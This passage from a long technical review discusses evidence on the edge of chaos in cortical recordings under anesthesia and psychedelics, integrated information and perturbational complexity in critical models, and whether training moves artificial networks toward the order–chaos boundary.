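These differences match the model's predictions for anesthesia and seizures. Plotted against K, complexity formed an inverted U, with conscious states at the top. To check this shape, Toker and colleagues fitted one line to the low values of K and another to the high ones, requiring the first to rise and the second to fall significantly. The univariate and concatenated versions passed, but the joint version failed because its rise was not significant (p = 0.137).

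The evidence for the rising side of the curve is also weaker, because it comes from three seizure patients. In the model, complexity rises more steeply on the periodic side than it falls on the chaotic side, but in the recordings the fall is steeper. One possible reason is that K can't exceed 1. If waking values are already high, even a large increase in chaos would raise K only a little, which would make the fall look steep.

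The main evidence from recordings that the waking cortex is on the chaotic side of the edge comes from LSD, which raised complexity and slightly lowered K. If complexity peaks at the edge, LSD moved the cortex closer to it, and since K fell, the cortex must have started on the chaotic side. People whose K fell more also tended to report a stronger experience (a correlation of 0.55). The argument depends on complexity indicating closeness to the edge, which Toker and colleagues had shown in simulations. They warn that K varies more near the edge and depends on how the signal is processed, so a recording from one side could easily be assigned to the other. With a fixed frequency cutoff instead of one chosen for each channel, the overall pattern was similar but less consistent for individual states.

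Toker and colleagues' use of "ordered" can also confuse readers of the network literature, where the word refers to the stable phase. Following a theory from physics, they use it for the chaotic phase, because chaos breaks a mathematical symmetry.

### Four patients and an adjustable index

To turn K into a possible medical test, Toker and colleagues defined an index c that is highest at a chosen value α:

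c = K/α if K is below α, and c = 1 − (K − α)/(1 − α) otherwise.

With α = 0.85, c is 1 at K = 0.85, 0.71 at K = 0.6 and 0.33 at K = 0.95. They tested 19 values of α on 12 subjects with both conscious and unconscious recordings: the five under anesthesia, the three with seizures and four people recovering from traumatic brain injury. Before correction for multiple tests, c was significantly higher during consciousness for every α from 0.65 to 0.85. After correction, the difference was significant only for α = 0.85 (p = 0.016).

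Doctors had recorded the four patients' brain activity with scalp electroencephalography (EEG). Toker and colleagues counted a patient as conscious if the patient could answer questions or make clearly purposeful movements. As the patients recovered, c and univariate complexity rose in all four. The other two versions of complexity didn't rise significantly.

This is weaker evidence than four successes out of four might suggest. K was higher during unconsciousness in three of the patients, as in anesthesia, but lower in the fourth, as in seizures. The index rose in all four because it counts a departure in either direction as a loss of criticality. The patients were also among the 12 subjects used to choose α, so their results don't test it independently. Some had received painkillers and anesthetics on the same day, at times that Toker and colleagues couldn't establish. The behavioral criterion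 also doesn't distinguish an unconscious patient from a conscious one who can't respond.

Across the 12 subjects, the joint version of complexity did not differ significantly between conscious and unconscious states (p = 0.107) or correlate significantly with c (p = 0.093). Values of c in the two states overlapped between people. Toker and colleagues suggest using c to follow a single patient over time instead of comparing patients.

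### Does anesthesia make the cortex more chaotic?

The finding that general anesthesia increases chaos may seem surprising, since an anesthetized brain responds less to the world. It also conflicts with a 2015 report by Solovey and colleagues that propofol makes activity in the macaque cortex more stable. Two of the four datasets in that report were the same recordings that Toker and colleagues used.

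The two groups measured different things. Solovey and colleagues fitted a linear model, in which the next state is a matrix times the present state plus random noise, and examined the matrix's eigenvalues. Such a model can show how fast activity fades, but it can't be chaotic, because differences between starting states either shrink, persist or grow without limit. Toker and colleagues argue that their data are neither linear nor mainly random, so they trust the test for chaos more.

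The conflict also shows a weakness in the general claim that unconscious brains move away from criticality. *Propofol-induced Unresponsiveness Is Associated with a Brain Network Phase Transition* cites the stabilizing effect of anesthesia as a sign of lost criticality, and Toker and colleagues interpret increased chaos the same way. If either result counts as support, the claim is hard to refute unless researchers first specify the measure and the direction of change.

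Later studies have mostly agreed with Toker and colleagues about the direction. In *Criticality supports cross-frequency cortical-thalamic information transfer during conscious states*, Toker, Müller and colleagues (2024) built a new model that included the thalamus, a deep brain structure that relays signals to and from the cortex. K correlated with this model's known exponents at 0.76, somewhat less than in the first model. They also calculated K for frequencies from 1 to 13 Hz in recordings from the thalamus and cortex of people and rodents. K increased in rats under propofol (p = 0.002), but the increase in ten human patients was not significant (p = 0.065). K fell in rats during seizures (p = 0.0078) and in five mice given the psychedelic drug 5-MeO-DMT (p = 0.0312). The three rodent p-values are the smallest the statistical test can give with so few animals, so K changed in the predicted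 direction in every animal.

Maschke, O'Byrne and colleagues (2024), in *Critical dynamics in spontaneous EEG predict anesthetic-induced loss of consciousness*, used a better design for separating consciousness from responsiveness. They analyzed scalp recordings from 15 healthy adults who received propofol, xenon or ketamine, with five people per drug. All 15 became unresponsive, but the ketamine group later reported vivid dreams, while the others reported no experience. Chaos increased under propofol and xenon but not under ketamine. The groups were small. Ketamine also acts on the brain differently from the other two drugs, so the difference in chaos could reflect the drug as well as the dreams.

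Under propofol and xenon, the avalanche measures shifted further into the quiet phase, where activity dies out, while the edge-of-chaos criterion placed the same anesthetized brain further into the chaotic phase. This would be expected if avalanche criticality and the edge of chaos are different boundaries, as they are in Kanders and Stoop's network.

Researchers in the laboratories of Miller and Fiete used another method. In 2024, they suggested that propofol disrupts the brain's balance between stability and excitability. Their later study found the same effect for three anesthetic drugs, which MIT's *Three anesthesia drugs all have the same effect in the brain* describes as destabilizing the brain.

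### A recurrent network fitted to a monkey's cortex

A second way to deal with missing equations is to infer them. Du and Huang (2025), in *Response function as a quantitative measure of consciousness in brain dynamics*, fitted recurrent networks to recordings from 128 electrodes on the cortex of one macaque while it was awake, under anesthesia and recovering. Each network had 128 units, one per electrode, and followed the same equation as the 1988 model, but its random weights were replaced with weights fitted to predict the next millisecond of the recording. Du and Huang fitted a new network to every two seconds of data.

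The equations let them calculate the largest Lyapunov exponent directly by following two nearby copies of each network. The exponent was highest under anesthesia, and the difference was significant. They also gave every unit the same tiny constant input and measured how much the average output changed after 5 and 10 milliseconds. This response was weakest under anesthesia, stronger during recovery and strongest during waking. One comparison, between anesthesia and recovery at 10 milliseconds over a 100-second window, was not significant (p = 0.094).

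Du and Huang interpret the weaker response as a sign of distance from the edge, because their earlier theory showed that a random network responds most strongly at the edge. The link is less direct here because the fitted networks have a time constant of one second, so after 5 milliseconds the input has had little time to circulate through the connections. Much of the measured response could just reflect how many units were on the steep part of the tanh curve.

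The fitted weights were weaker and sparser under anesthesia, which would reduce chaos in the random networks of the 1988 model, yet the exponent was highest in that state. The arrangement of the weights must therefore matter as well as their overall size. When Du and Huang removed the strongest connections from one waking network, its irregular activity collapsed to a fixed point.

An exponent calculated in this way is exact for the fitted network, but the network may be a poor copy of the cortex. Brain signals change little within a millisecond, so even a bad model can predict the next millisecond well. When Du and Huang let the networks run freely for 200 milliseconds, their activity drifted away from the recording. They attribute this to chaos, but errors in the fit would also cause it. The fitted networks received no input, so the fit had to attribute the effects of any signals from outside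 the recorded areas to the connections. The significance tests treated successive stretches from the same monkey as separate samples, so they show that its recordings differed between states, but not how much monkeys vary.

### Comparing the two toolkits

| | Artificial network | Brain recording with the 0-1 test |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | equations and complete state | signals from electrodes or sensors |
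| Result | exponents, as rates per step or unit of time | K, a number between 0 and 1 |
| Noise | absent, or identical in both copies | unknown, and must be weak |
| Filtering | none needed | only slow waves, below about 3 Hz in the 2022 study |
| Scale | individual units | summed activity of very many neurons |
| Input | known and repeatable | unknown and unrepeatable |

The difference in input matters most. If a reservoir deep in its ordered phase receives a signal from the chaotic Lorenz system, as in Carroll's experiments, an engineer would give two copies the same signal, see them converge and report a negative exponent. A neuroscientist with only a recording of the reservoir's activity would see a deterministic, chaotic signal and expect a high K. Both would be right, because the engineer is measuring the reservoir alone and the neuroscientist is measuring the reservoir together with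 the source of its input. Checking that the signal is deterministic wouldn't reveal that the chaos comes from the input, since the Lorenz signal contains no noise. Similarly, a stable cortex driven by chaotic activity from another part of the brain could look chaotic.

Averaging over many units can also hide chaos. In the 1988 model, the units fluctuate almost independently, so the average of N units fluctuates only about 1/√N as much as a single unit. An electrode that averaged a million such units would register a thousandth of a single unit's fluctuation, however chaotic the network was. Large electrodes detect brain activity because many neurons rise and fall together, so the 0-1 test measures chaos in that shared, slow activity. Toker and colleagues say it is unclear whether their results extend to faster rhythms, or whether one could separate chaos in fast rhythms from chaos in slow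 ones.

Toker and colleagues applied the same estimator, K, to brains and to simulations of the cortex and a few other noisy dynamical systems, but not to a trained artificial network. They cite results on echo state networks and deep networks as evidence that the edge is useful, and describe these networks as having their highest capacity at this same critical point. The papers on those networks locate the edge with exponents or with the factor χ, which is calculated from the weight and bias variances without recording any activity. Du and Huang calculated an ordinary exponent for a network that imitates a brain, but not for the brain itself.

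To compare K directly with Lyapunov exponents, one could take a recurrent network whose exponents are known, sum the activity of groups of units to imitate electrodes, filter the sums to the slow range, add noise and calculate K from ten-second stretches. If K tracked the exponents in random, trained and driven networks, a given K would mean roughly the same thing in a network and in a recording. The test would be harder to set up for a deep feedforward network, which produces one pattern per layer rather than a continuous signal.

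For brains, Toker and colleagues propose a test closer to the two-copies method. They suggest stimulating the cortex repeatedly with magnetic pulses and measuring how consistent the responses are, since strong chaos should make them less consistent. Some evidence fits this idea. The anesthetic desflurane makes the timing of neurons' spikes vary more from trial to trial, though brain-scanning studies of how anesthesia affects variability have given mixed results. However, the brain isn't in the same state before each pulse, so the test can't separate the growth of small differences from differences that were already there. Researchers have also tried a related clinical measure, the complexity of the response to a pulse, on both recurrent networks and people.

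## Integrated information and perturbational complexity near critical points

Integrated information is a measure from a theory of consciousness. The same theory inspired perturbational complexity, which measures how complex the brain's response to a pulse is. Researchers have calculated both in models with known critical points. Several studies report a peak at or near a critical point, but the position of the peak depends on how the measure is defined. In most of these models, the critical point is not the edge of chaos.

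### Integrated information

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed integrated information theory in 2004. It identifies consciousness with information that a system generates as a whole. Integrated information (Φ) is a family of measures of how much more a system's parts constrain its states together than separately.

To calculate it, one starts from the system's present state and works out how probable each next state is. Then one cuts the system in two, replaces every signal that crosses the cut with random noise, and works out the probabilities again. The distance D between the two sets of probabilities shows how much the connections across the cut matter. A system has many possible cuts, and the theory uses the one that makes the least difference, called the minimum information partition:

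φ = min over all cuts of D( p(next | now), p_cut(next | now) ).

In a system of two on/off units that copy each other's last state, on-off is always followed by off-on. Cutting the connections between the units makes each copy noise instead, so all four next states are equally likely. φ is the distance between the next-state distributions with and without the cut, which here is 2 bits. If each unit copies its own last state instead, no information crosses the cut and φ is zero, although the system is just as predictable.

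Version 3.0 of the theory, from 2014, repeats the calculation for the system's past state and keeps the smaller of the two values. It also calculates φ for every subset of units and measures how much a further cut changes the whole collection, which gives Φ for the system. Because N units have 2^N − 1 subsets, the full calculation is impractical beyond about a dozen units. Researchers therefore study tiny networks, networks with a special symmetry, or substitutes for Φ.

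### The perturbational complexity index

The perturbational complexity index (PCI) was designed for living brains. Casali and colleagues introduced it in 2013. A magnetic coil on the scalp sends a brief pulse into the cortex while EEG records the response. A computer then fills in a table with one row per location and one column per moment, writing 1 wherever the activity is significantly different from its level before the pulse and 0 elsewhere. The Lempel-Ziv algorithm counts the pieces C needed to build the table, and

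PCI = C·log₂(L) / (H·L),

where L is the number of entries and H is their entropy, which is 1 bit if half the entries are 1 and less if most are the same. A random table with the same share of 1s would score about 1. If the response stays close to the stimulated spot, or spreads everywhere in the same form, the table compresses well and the index is low. A high value requires a response that is both widespread and varied, which is the combination that integrated information theory associates with consciousness. But PCI is not an estimate of Φ, since it involves no cuts.

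The best evidence for PCI is that it matches what people later report experiencing, even for periods when they couldn't respond. Breyton, Fousek and colleagues (2025), in *Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms*, describe volunteers given the three drugs that Maschke and colleagues also compared. PCI fell under xenon and propofol, but under ketamine it stayed above 0.31, the usual threshold for consciousness. Ketamine was the only drug after which people reported dreams.

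PCIst, which Comolatti and colleagues published in 2019, extends the idea to any system that one can push and observe. The "st" stands for state transitions, which replace compression as the measure of complexity:

1. Record the activity of all units during a baseline period and during the response to a push.
2. Reduce the response to its principal components, the few patterns across units that account for most of the variation, and keep those that stand out clearly from the baseline.
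3. For each component, measure the distance between its values at every pair of moments.
4. Choose a threshold and count how often these distances cross it, separately for the baseline and the response.
5. Use the threshold at which the response exceeds the baseline by the largest margin, and record that margin.
6. Add up the margins of all the components.

The score is the number of components multiplied by the average number of extra transitions, and it has no fixed maximum. It depends on the baseline as much as on the response, so a system that is already very active before the push can score close to zero.

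### Φ in models of magnets

The Ising model, which physicists developed to explain magnetism, consists of units that are each +1 or −1 and tend to align with one another, while noise disturbs them. In the ordered phase, which occurs with strong connections or little noise, most units align. In the disordered phase, which occurs with weak connections or much noise, the units behave almost independently. The irregularity of the disordered phase comes from the noise, so the critical point between these phases is not a boundary between stability and chaos.

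In *The Emergence of Integrated Information, Complexity, and 'Consciousness' at Criticality* (2020), Popiel, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues simulated 159 Ising networks of five units, with random positive connections between all pairs. They calculated Φ at 200 temperatures, where a higher temperature means more noise. Φ was high at low temperatures and fell as the temperature rose, as did the alignment of the units. Despite the title, Φ did not peak at the critical temperature, but the size of its fluctuations over time did.

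Popiel and colleagues argue that the critical point is special because Φ has both large values and large fluctuations only there. But integrated information theory equates the amount of consciousness with Φ, not with its variability. Taken literally, their result implies that an almost frozen network has a large amount of consciousness. Their five-unit networks are also too small for a sharp phase transition. They confirmed the usual critical behavior in networks of up to 250 units for the magnetic quantities, but not for Φ.

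Aguilera (2019), in *Scaling Behaviour and Critical Phase Transitions in Integrated Information Theory*, studied much larger systems by giving every connection the same strength, J/N. The calculation then depends only on how many units are active, and the cut that makes the least difference always isolates a single unit. With these simplifications, φ can be calculated for up to 256 units and, for some versions of φ, in the infinite limit. The model's critical point is at J = 1.

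Under the assumptions of version 3.0, φ did not peak there. Aguilera changed them one at a time to see which mattered.

| Choice in the calculation | One option | Another option |
|---|---|---|
| When noise enters the cut connections | first step only: φ peaks in the ordered phase | every step: φ grows around the critical point |
| Which past states count as likely | all equally: φ for the past is largest far into the ordered phase | those the system usually visits: largest near the critical point |
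| How units outside the measured part behave | held fixed: peak in the ordered phase | as normal: peak at the critical point |
| How to measure distance between probabilities | Wasserstein distance: peak grows with system size | Kullback–Leibler divergence: peak shrinks with system size |

Version 3.0 uses the first option in each row. The Wasserstein distance measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, used in the two-unit example, compares the probabilities of each state and ignores how similar the states are. It is more common in other versions of Φ.

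Version 3.0 also treats some outside units as sources of random noise, which moves the peak instead of removing it. If a quarter of the units are treated as noise, the rest receive only three quarters of the usual coordinated input, so the peak should appear near J = 4/3, where the actual system has no critical point.

System size can also change which units have the highest φ. Aguilera coupled one group of units strongly to a second group that represented its environment. In systems of 8 or 16 units, the first group alone had the higher φ, while in systems of 64 or 128 units the two groups together did. In integrated information theory, consciousness is located where integration is greatest, so a calculation on a small model could identify the wrong part of a large one.

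These results are weak evidence that integrated information naturally peaks at critical points, because Aguilera expected a good measure to detect the phase transition and recommended the assumptions under which it did. In the infinite limit, the revised φ for the next state is half the rate at which the units' average activity changes with J, and is about 4 at J = 1.01 and about 43 at J = 1.0001. That rate is a kind of susceptibility, which is by definition largest at a critical point.

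In the same limit, the average activity m changes at each step to tanh(J·m). This is also the equation for identical excitatory tanh units, which pass from silence to lasting activity without chaos. A measure of integration can therefore become infinite at a critical point in a system that is never chaotic. Aguilera also asks whether such a simple system should have unlimited integration, and notes an older criticism that simple arrangements of units can have an arbitrarily large Φ.

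In *Information Transfer and Criticality in the Ising Model on the Human Connectome*, Marinazzo, Pellicoro and colleagues (2014) simulated the Ising model on a map of the human brain's wiring and found that the total information transfer between units peaked at the critical temperature. Boedecker and colleagues also measured information transfer in their reservoirs. A system can have high information transfer without being strongly integrated in the sense of Φ.

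### Whole-brain models

Kim and Lee (2019), in *Criticality as a Determinant of Integrated Information Φ in Human Brain Networks*, studied a critical point between incoherence and synchrony. They modeled 78 regions of the cortex as oscillators with natural frequencies near 10 Hz, connected according to brain scans of 80 young adults. The oscillators became more synchronized as the coupling grew stronger, and Kim and Lee located the critical point at the coupling strength where synchrony fluctuated most.

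Calculating Φ for 78 regions was impossible, so the study used a substitute based on an earlier version of the theory. It took 200 random groups of eight signals and found the minimum partition among the 127 ways of dividing each group in two. It then subtracted the values from shuffled signals and averaged the results. This average peaked at nearly the same coupling as the fluctuations in synchrony, and a second method of estimating Φ gave a consistent result. At that coupling, regions with more connections were also more closely locked to the others (a correlation of 0.57), but this relation was weak or absent at the other couplings.

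They then calculated both quantities from the EEG of seven volunteers who inhaled increasing and then decreasing doses of the anesthetic sevoflurane. Both were highest when the volunteers responded to spoken commands and fell when they stopped responding. Kim and Lee conclude that criticality is a necessary condition for a high Φ in the brain. The EEG data show a correlation, and both quantities came from the same 8–12 Hz signals, so a drug that alters this rhythm could change both. Kim and Lee also note that an unresponsive person can still be conscious.

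In simulations, researchers can calculate PCI directly from the modeled regions instead of estimating their activity from the scalp. *Emergent complexity and rhythms in evoked and spontaneous dynamics* (2025), for example, uses each region's voltage. Breyton and colleagues simulated 84 brain regions that switch between high and low activity. They added a brief current to one region and divided the complexity of activity over the next ten seconds by that of the same simulation without the current. The current increased complexity up to fivefold at an intermediate coupling of about 0.55 and had little effect far from this value.

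Each value in this result is the maximum over many starting states and stimulated regions, and some pulses near the same coupling reduced complexity. The complexity of spontaneous activity rose abruptly around the intermediate coupling and stayed high at stronger coupling, without a peak. Toker and colleagues used spontaneous activity to argue that complexity is highest at the edge, so results for spontaneous activity may not carry over to responses to pulses, or the reverse.

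### PCIst in networks that read digits

*Transition to chaos separates learning regimes and relates to measure of consciousness*, a bioRxiv preprint by Mastrovito, Liu and colleagues (2024), makes the most direct connection between a clinical measure of consciousness and the edge of chaos. They calculated both the largest Lyapunov exponent and PCIst for recurrent networks, which they say nobody had done before.

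Each network had 198 tanh units and updated in discrete steps. It received an image of a handwritten digit one row at a time, over 28 steps, and had to name the digit after the last row. The number of connections per unit took eight values from 4 to 198. Five wiring settings ranged from connections only between neighboring units to connections only between random ones, with mixtures in between. The gain took twelve values from 0.5 to 5, with individual weights scaled down as the number of connections grew. Ten random networks for each combination gave 4,800 in all.

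Mastrovito and colleagues calculated the exponents from the Jacobians over the 28 steps in which a network read an image. The largest exponent first became positive at a gain of 1.25 in fully connected networks and 2.5 in random networks with four connections per unit. Whether connections ran to neighbors or to random units mattered little, except in the sparsest networks. The values are approximate because the gains were at least 0.25 apart and the exponents were averaged over only 28 steps, although the average should run over unlimited time.

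For PCIst, the perturbation was a set of images of one digit, lasting all 28 steps, and the baseline was 28 steps of weak random noise. A magnetic pulse, by contrast, lasts a fraction of a millisecond and carries no pattern for the brain to recognize.

Before training, PCIst rose with the gain, peaked on the stable side of the transition, and then fell steeply. It was close to zero by the gain at which the exponent became positive or, in sparser networks, just beyond it. Mastrovito and colleagues nevertheless write in their introduction and discussion that the score peaks at the edge of chaos. The decline began closer to the edge in networks of 500 and 1,000 units, so the peak might coincide with the edge in an infinitely large network, though three sizes are too few to establish that.

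The baseline may explain part of the gap. Input suppresses chaos, and the exponents describe networks processing digits, while the baseline contains almost no input. A network could then be stable while processing digits but amplify the baseline's weak noise into strong activity of its own, which would leave little for the response to add. This doesn't explain why the gap narrows in larger networks.

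### What training changed

Training for 100 passes through the data moved the largest exponent closer to zero. The shift was large in networks that started stable and much smaller in those that started chaotic. Accuracy rose with the initial gain up to the transition. Networks slightly past the transition were still accurate and learned faster, but accuracy collapsed in densely connected networks at gains of about 3 and above. Adding noise to the images harmed performance more in networks that started chaotic.

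In networks below the transition, training changed the recurrent weights a lot and produced low-dimensional activity suited to the task, which researchers call rich learning. Above it, the recurrent weights changed less and the activity had more dimensions, which they call lazy learning. A reservoir is the extreme case of lazy learning, since its recurrent weights don't change at all. At the transition, the attractor's dimension had passed 10 in most networks, which was the number of digits they had to distinguish. When they had to distinguish only two digits, it had passed 2.

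PCIst fell during training in the networks that started out stable, as they moved toward the edge of chaos. These networks therefore scored higher with random weights, before learning to recognize digits, than they did afterward.

### Wiring from the mouse brain

Mastrovito and colleagues then replaced the random connections with two kinds of wiring from mice. The first came from tracing experiments that measured the density of connections among 198 brain regions. The experiments don't show whether a connection excites or inhibits, so the team assigned the signs at random. The resulting networks became chaotic at a higher gain than the fully connected random networks and were less chaotic beyond it, but recognized digits about equally well. The heavier tail of their weight distribution probably explains the difference in chaos, which fits the later results of Xie and colleagues.

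The second kind of network came from electron microscopy of 198 neighboring neurons in the visual cortex of one mouse, 146 excitatory and 52 inhibitory. The total volume of the synapses between two neurons set the strength of their connection, and the type of neuron set its sign. These networks were chaotic only at gains around 1 to 1.25. At higher gains the exponent became negative again, which didn't happen in the random networks.

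To find what caused the stability, the team altered the wiring in eight ways. Shuffling all the weights removed the stability, as did keeping only the distribution of weights, only the pattern of connections or only the separation of excitatory and inhibitory neurons. Shuffling weights within each of the four connection types (excitatory to inhibitory, for example) preserved it, as did reversing every sign. The stability depended on the average weights of the four types being large compared with the variation around them. Strong excitation and inhibition then produced a regular oscillation that suppressed the chaos. When the team doubled the variation in a simplified version of the network, the usual transition to chaos returned.

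PCIst stayed low in the stable range at high gains because the oscillation was already strong in the baseline and an image added almost nothing. These networks had mouse wiring and were not chaotic, yet scored about as low as chaotic ones. A low PCIst therefore doesn't show that a network is chaotic, and the score can't measure distance from the edge. The networks also performed worse than random networks with the same number of connections, except at gains below 0.5, where the two performed equally well.

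### The conflict with recordings from the cortex

In both studies, complexity peaks and then falls on either side. Under propofol, chaos increases and PCI falls, and in the recurrent networks more chaos also went with a lower PCIst. But Toker and colleagues inferred that the waking cortex is slightly on the chaotic side of the edge. If the cortex behaved like these networks, awake people would therefore score close to zero, but they score high.

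The inference about the waking cortex may be wrong, since it depends mainly on small changes under LSD. The two results may also concern different kinds of chaos. The 0-1 chaos test picks up shared slow waves and the effects of their input, while the exponents describe 198 units that receive the same input twice. Slow activity could be weakly chaotic while the response to a pulse, which lasts less than a second, stays consistent across pulses. Calculating both K and PCIst for the same recurrent network, in runs far longer than 28 steps, could test this.

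### A high score outside the brain

If PCIst measured consciousness in any system, the networks just short of chaos would be the most likely of the 4,800 to be conscious. Mastrovito and colleagues suggest that consciousness "as measured by PCIst" may have evolved as a consequence of selection for rich learning, but they don't claim that these networks are conscious. Their suggestion depends on PCIst measuring the same thing in a network as in a person.

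There is little reason to think it does. Researchers validated PCI on people, who can say afterwards whether they were conscious. People's brains are also alike in nearly every other respect, so a difference in the score can indicate a difference in state. No such check exists for a digit classifier. PCIst also depends on how many components the researcher keeps and how long the recording lasts, so a cutoff derived from patients doesn't apply to a network of 198 units observed for 28 steps.

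PCI can also respond differently in different preparations of living neurons. In *Spontaneous and Perturbational Complexity in Cortical Cultures* (2021), Colombi, Nieus and colleagues grew neurons from the cortex of rat embryos on a grid of electrodes and gave them carbachol, a drug that mimics a chemical signal of wakefulness. The spontaneous activity became much more complex, but PCI rose only moderately, unlike in slices of cortex and intact brains. They suggest that a high PCI also requires the architecture of the cortex, which the cultures lack. In the digit networks, though, PCIst rose and fell in much the same way with random wiring.

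The comparison before and after training is the clearest difficulty. If PCIst tracked consciousness in these networks, random weights would be enough to make a network conscious, and learning to read digits would make it less conscious. It is more plausible that conscious brains share a widespread and varied response with many systems that are not conscious. The peak in a digit classifier therefore counts against using the score beyond brains, but it doesn't weaken the case for PCI in patients, where doctors use it to compare one human brain with another.

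## Whether training moves networks toward the edge of chaos

Papers on artificial networks and the edge of chaos often treat three claims as one: that a network should start at the edge, that training moves it there, and that the best-performing trained networks are there. The theory of initialization supports the first claim for very deep networks without residual connections and normalization. For example, Ghavasieh and colleagues compared tanh networks of 200 to 500 layers and found that starting near the critical weight variance mattered more in deeper networks.

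The first claim could be true without the other two, because training changes every weight. A network could start at the edge and leave it, or pass through it during training. Most of the evidence for the second and third claims comes from image classifiers, while most of the evidence against them comes from recurrent networks.

### Eighty image classifiers

*Critical dynamics governs deep learning* (Vock and Meisel, 2025) measured 80 classifiers that others had trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labeled photographs in 1,000 classes.

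To find a classifier's exponent, they multiply the Jacobians of its layers at a given image. The largest singular value Λ of the product is the factor by which the network stretches a tiny change to the image in the most sensitive direction, and the exponent is

λ = (ln Λ)/l,

where l is the number of layers. A 50-layer network that stretches such a change 7.4-fold has an exponent of 0.04. Their second measure is the average size of the output activity divided by that of the input activity. They treat this as a branching ratio, so its distance from 1 also counts as distance from criticality.

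All 80 exponents were positive, so every network was on the chaotic side by this measure. The exponents were closer to zero in more accurate networks and in newer ones, and the rank correlation between exponent and time was −0.46. Both measures of distance fell more than tenfold over about a decade. The measures of dynamics accounted for 32–50% of the variation in accuracy, compared with 7–20% for the two measures of size, number of layers and number of parameters. All four measures together accounted for just over 60%.

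The finding that every network was on the chaotic side depends partly on the choice of exponent. Vock and Meisel's exponent measures growth in the most sensitive direction, which always grows at least as fast as an ordinary one. *Competing nonlinearities, criticality, and order-to-chaos transition in deep networks*, a 2026 paper, instead follows an ordinary small perturbation and averages its growth per layer, which gives half the logarithm of χ. By the formula of Pennington and colleagues, a 20-layer ReLU network exactly on its critical line stretches its most sensitive direction about tenfold, so Vock and Meisel's method would assign it an exponent of about 0.12. If their method gives an exponent of zero, no direction grows and most shrink, which the theory of initialization would class as ordered.

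No network had a negative exponent, so the correlation also can't distinguish between two explanations. Accuracy might peak at the edge, or it might keep improving as networks become less sensitive to small changes in the image. Telling these apart would require testing whether accuracy falls again in ordered networks, whose exponents are negative.

The exponent can also change when a classifier's decisions do not. A classifier picks the class with the largest output, so dividing all the weights and biases in its final layer by 7.4 changes none of its choices. In the 50-layer example, this would reduce the exponent from 0.04 to zero. A training method that makes outputs smaller could therefore make a network look closer to critical for reasons unrelated to how signals pass through its layers.

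Newer networks also have different architectures and training methods, any of which could raise accuracy and lower the exponent without one causing the other. Vock and Meisel partly addressed this by controlling for differences between 21 groups of architectures. They also compared two sets of published weights for the same architectures. The newer weights raised accuracy by a median of 2.81%, and the largest singular value fell in most networks. The median fall was only 0.27, though, while the interquartile range of the changes was 17.7. This comparison holds the architecture constant but not the training recipe, which changed in several ways at once.

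### Penalizing distance from the edge

Changing the exponent directly gives better evidence. Vock and Meisel trained a network with two hidden layers on MNIST and added α·(λ_t − λ)² to its loss, where λ_t is a target exponent and α is the penalty's strength. Ordinary training left the exponent positive. The penalty kept it near zero and raised test accuracy for all four initialization rules they tried. They also tried targets of −0.2 and 0.2, and accuracy was best when the exponent ended at zero and the penalty was moderate.

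This tests exponents on both sides of zero, unlike the survey. However, in a network this shallow, an exponent of zero means only that no small change to the image produces a larger change in the output. An intermediate sensitivity worked best for this network, but it is unclear whether that is related to the order-chaos boundary of deep or recurrent networks.

Vock and Meisel used the same penalty on a network that had to learn up to 2,000 tasks in sequence, each requiring it to distinguish two classes of ImageNet pictures. Under ordinary training, the network gradually lost its ability to learn new tasks while its exponent rose far above zero. The penalty prevented much of this, and so did an existing method that resets a few little-used units. When plotted against the exponent, accuracy fell on the same curve for both methods. Vock and Meisel conclude that distance from criticality controls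 accuracy. That is plausible here, but both methods could also work by preventing other damage, such as very large weights, that also raises the exponent.

Their last experiment is harder to interpret. They trained an image generator on MNIST, trained the next generator on its output, and repeated this for 40 generations. The images got steadily worse, and after generation 25 a classifier identified the digits no better than chance. The exponent started slightly above zero, reached zero around generations 15 to 25 and then abruptly became negative, so the generators were closest to the edge while quality was already declining. The negative exponent may just result from the collapse, since a generator that produces the same image whatever its input is insensitive to that input. With the penalty, which forces the output to keep depending on the input, the classifier's accuracy after 40 generations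 was 94.7%.

Benati, Londei and colleagues (2025), in *Lyapunov Learning at the Onset of Chaos*, applied a similar penalty to a small network that predicts the next point of the Lorenz system. This network can take its own predictions as input, so its exponent describes a process in time. Halfway through training, they changed the Lorenz system's parameters, switching it from a slowly converging path to a chaotic one. The penalty nearly halved the error after the switch, averaged over ten runs, while two common alternatives, dropout and a penalty on squared weights, increased it.

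Without the penalty, the exponent was consistently negative. Ordinary training thus left this network on the ordered side and Vock and Meisel's classifiers on the chaotic side. A perfect copy of the chaotic system would have a positive exponent, so the edge was not the right final state for the task. Benati and colleagues suggest a different reason for the benefit, that a network near the edge can adapt faster when its data change.

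### Crossing the edge during training

In *Optimal Machine Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, Feng, Zhang and Lai (2019) tested image classifiers for chaos by running them in a loop. They made one hidden layer near the end as large as the input image, then repeatedly fed its activity back in as a new image. A network counts as chaotic if two almost identical starting images end up far apart.

Feng and colleagues checked the networks after each pass through the training data. A network with two hidden layers, trained on small pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), began in the ordered phase and became chaotic. Its test loss was lowest at the seventh of 20 passes, when it was close to the edge. A convolutional network, the standard type for images, did best at the fifth pass, also near the edge. Both then began to overfit, doing better on the training images but worse on new ones. Two modern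 architectures, ResNet and DenseNet, started on the chaotic side and moved toward the edge as their accuracy improved. A very deep DenseNet stayed chaotic until they added dropout and weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights.

The loop is an artificial test because the classifier never runs this way, and the test's result can depend on how the units are numbered. Suppose the layers in the loop turn two numbers (a, b) into (2b, 0). Repeating this gives (0, 0) within two steps. Swapping the two output units, along with their connections to the final layer, leaves the classifier's decisions unchanged, but the loop now turns (a, b) into (0, 2b), so the second number doubles at every step. In large networks with nearly random weights, the numbering probably matters little because growth depends mainly on the overall size of the weights.

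Language models feed their output back in as input when they generate text, so a loop exponent would describe a process they actually run. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) measures how much the layers of language models stretch small differences at successive stages of training, but notes that nobody has measured the exponent of text generation.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Edge of chaos as a guiding principle for modern neural network training*, explain why training might carry a network to the edge. They used a tanh network with one hidden layer of 784 units, as many as there are pixels in a Fashion-MNIST image. They located it relative to the edge from the variance of its weights alone, multiplied by 784 and written J², which puts the edge at J² = 1. They started it at 0.25. During training, J² grew in a straight line,

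J² = A·(number of passes) + C, with A proportional to η/((1 − α)·B),

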